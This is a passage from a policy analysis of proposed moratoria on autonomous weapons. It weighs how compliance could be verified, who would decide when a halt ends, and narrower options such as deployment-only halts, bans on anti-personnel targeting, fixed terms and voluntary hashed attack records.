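A public contest could make the condition concrete. Independent engineers could forge 29 attack records, mix them with genuine ones and ask inspectors to find the forgeries. If the inspectors caught all 29, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that they would catch at least 90 percent of forgeries of that kind. They would also have to avoid accusing honest owners. If they wrongly rejected one genuine record in 100, checking 150 genuine records would produce one or two false accusations on average, and each could cause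 a diplomatic crisis. The result would hold only for tricks the engineers had thought of, so the parties would have to repeat the contest as forgery methods improved.

Someone must then declare that the condition has been met. Under Heyns's proposal, each government would decide when to lift its own moratorium, and a government impatient to resume would find the evidence sufficient. A panel of scientists could judge the contest more impartially, but it could not decide how much risk a country should accept. If the CCW's 128 parties decided, the result would depend on whether they needed consensus to lift the halt, which would let any one of them prolong it indefinitely, or to extend it, which would let any one of them end it.

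If compliance can never be verified, a halt on development until it can be is a permanent ban. People who want a permanent ban should argue for one openly, because governments that agreed to a pause would feel deceived. The argument against binding commitments has a similar problem, because a government that waits for complete verification before accepting any limit may never accept one. A review date would help in both cases. The parties could agree that if no verification method had proved adequate after three years, they would replace the halt with whatever limits they could check by then and let the rest lapse.

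### Narrower options

Some of the difficulties disappear if states stop only part of the work, or stop for a limited time.

| Option | What could continue | What others would have to check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | Research, testing and production | That units in the field have no approved autonomous mode | Software held ready on a server |
| No weapons that target people | Autonomous weapons against vehicles, ships and radars | Target profiles, and what the weapons hit | A people detector kept for another stated purpose |
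| A full halt for a fixed term | Nothing covered by the halt until it ends | The same as for an open-ended halt | Secret preparation for the last day |
| Voluntary recording of attacks | Everything | That records match their hashes and cover every launch | Attacks by units outside the scheme |

A halt on deployment alone would avoid two objections to a halt on development, that it would end useful research and that it would leave a country unable to respond if another cheated. The United States could use an existing procedure, which requires a second senior approval before most autonomous weapons enter service. Officials could withhold that approval, and Congress could ask whether they had. However, the procedure does not cover every autonomous weapon, and other governments would see little evidence of the halt beyond its announcement. Deployment is also hard to define when a weapon is partly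 software. If soldiers already carry homing drones, an army could say that it had deployed no autonomous weapons right up to the moment it sent the drones a software update that made them autonomous.

A halt limited to weapons that target people would have more political support. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Sri Lanka and Palestine all want to prohibit such weapons permanently, and a temporary halt could prevent armies from fielding them while negotiations continue. The halt would not affect missile defences or munitions that attack radars, so armies would give up less. Checking compliance before use would be as hard as it would be under a permanent ban, because drones need to detect people to avoid them. After an attack, investigators would have to decide whether the drone had aimed at a soldier or at the motorcycle he was riding. Much of the evidence would come from wars in which one side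 controlled the site of the attack.

A fixed term would remove the argument over when the halt should end, and it can win support that a permanent ban would not. In 1992 the US Congress banned exports of anti-personnel mines for one year, though it would have refused to ban them permanently. It then extended the ban, and dozens of other countries adopted export moratoria before the Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1997. The precedent is modest, since arms exports involve a buyer and a shipment, which makes them easier to detect than weapons development, and American forces kept their own mines.

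States could set a halt on autonomy to expire at the end of 2028, when the GGE's mandate ends. A country that complied while its rival cheated would lose two years at most. But a short halt also gives a cheating state less time to make a mistake that exposes it. In the earlier example of a secret programme, the chance of exposure would be 36 percent over two years instead of 67 percent over five. The last months would be tense, because every army would expect the others to have weapons ready.

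Voluntary recording, which Altmann suggested for the time before any treaty, would require the least of governments. A government would promise to keep records of its own attacks and produce some of them later, without giving up any weapon. Gubrud and Altmann expected participants to benefit by showing that they complied, which would encourage others to comply, and by refuting false accusations. That would partly address Trumbull's worry about secrecy. Voluntary recording should also be compatible with Turkey's refusal to share source code and training data, because nobody can recover either from a hash.

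Trumbull suggests that an agreement might include a non-binding annex of good practices, as the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war does. His examples include limits on area and duration, and recording could be added. The GGE could include recording in its text by 2028, whether or not that text becomes binding. Governments that object to new legal obligations might accept a non-binding practice more easily, although some would still object to keeping evidence that a court could demand.

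The main risk is that a government could record only the attacks it was proud of, then present those valid records as proof of good conduct. A promise to keep records would be worth little unless it covered every launch by a named unit or type of drone, and someone independent counted the launches. Large drones that return to base would be the obvious place to begin. A year of such records would show engineers how often jamming, damaged disks and faulty clocks make an honest owner look guilty, which they need to know before anyone relies on the records to accuse a state of cheating. The records would not show whether the government was developing autonomous weapons elsewhere.
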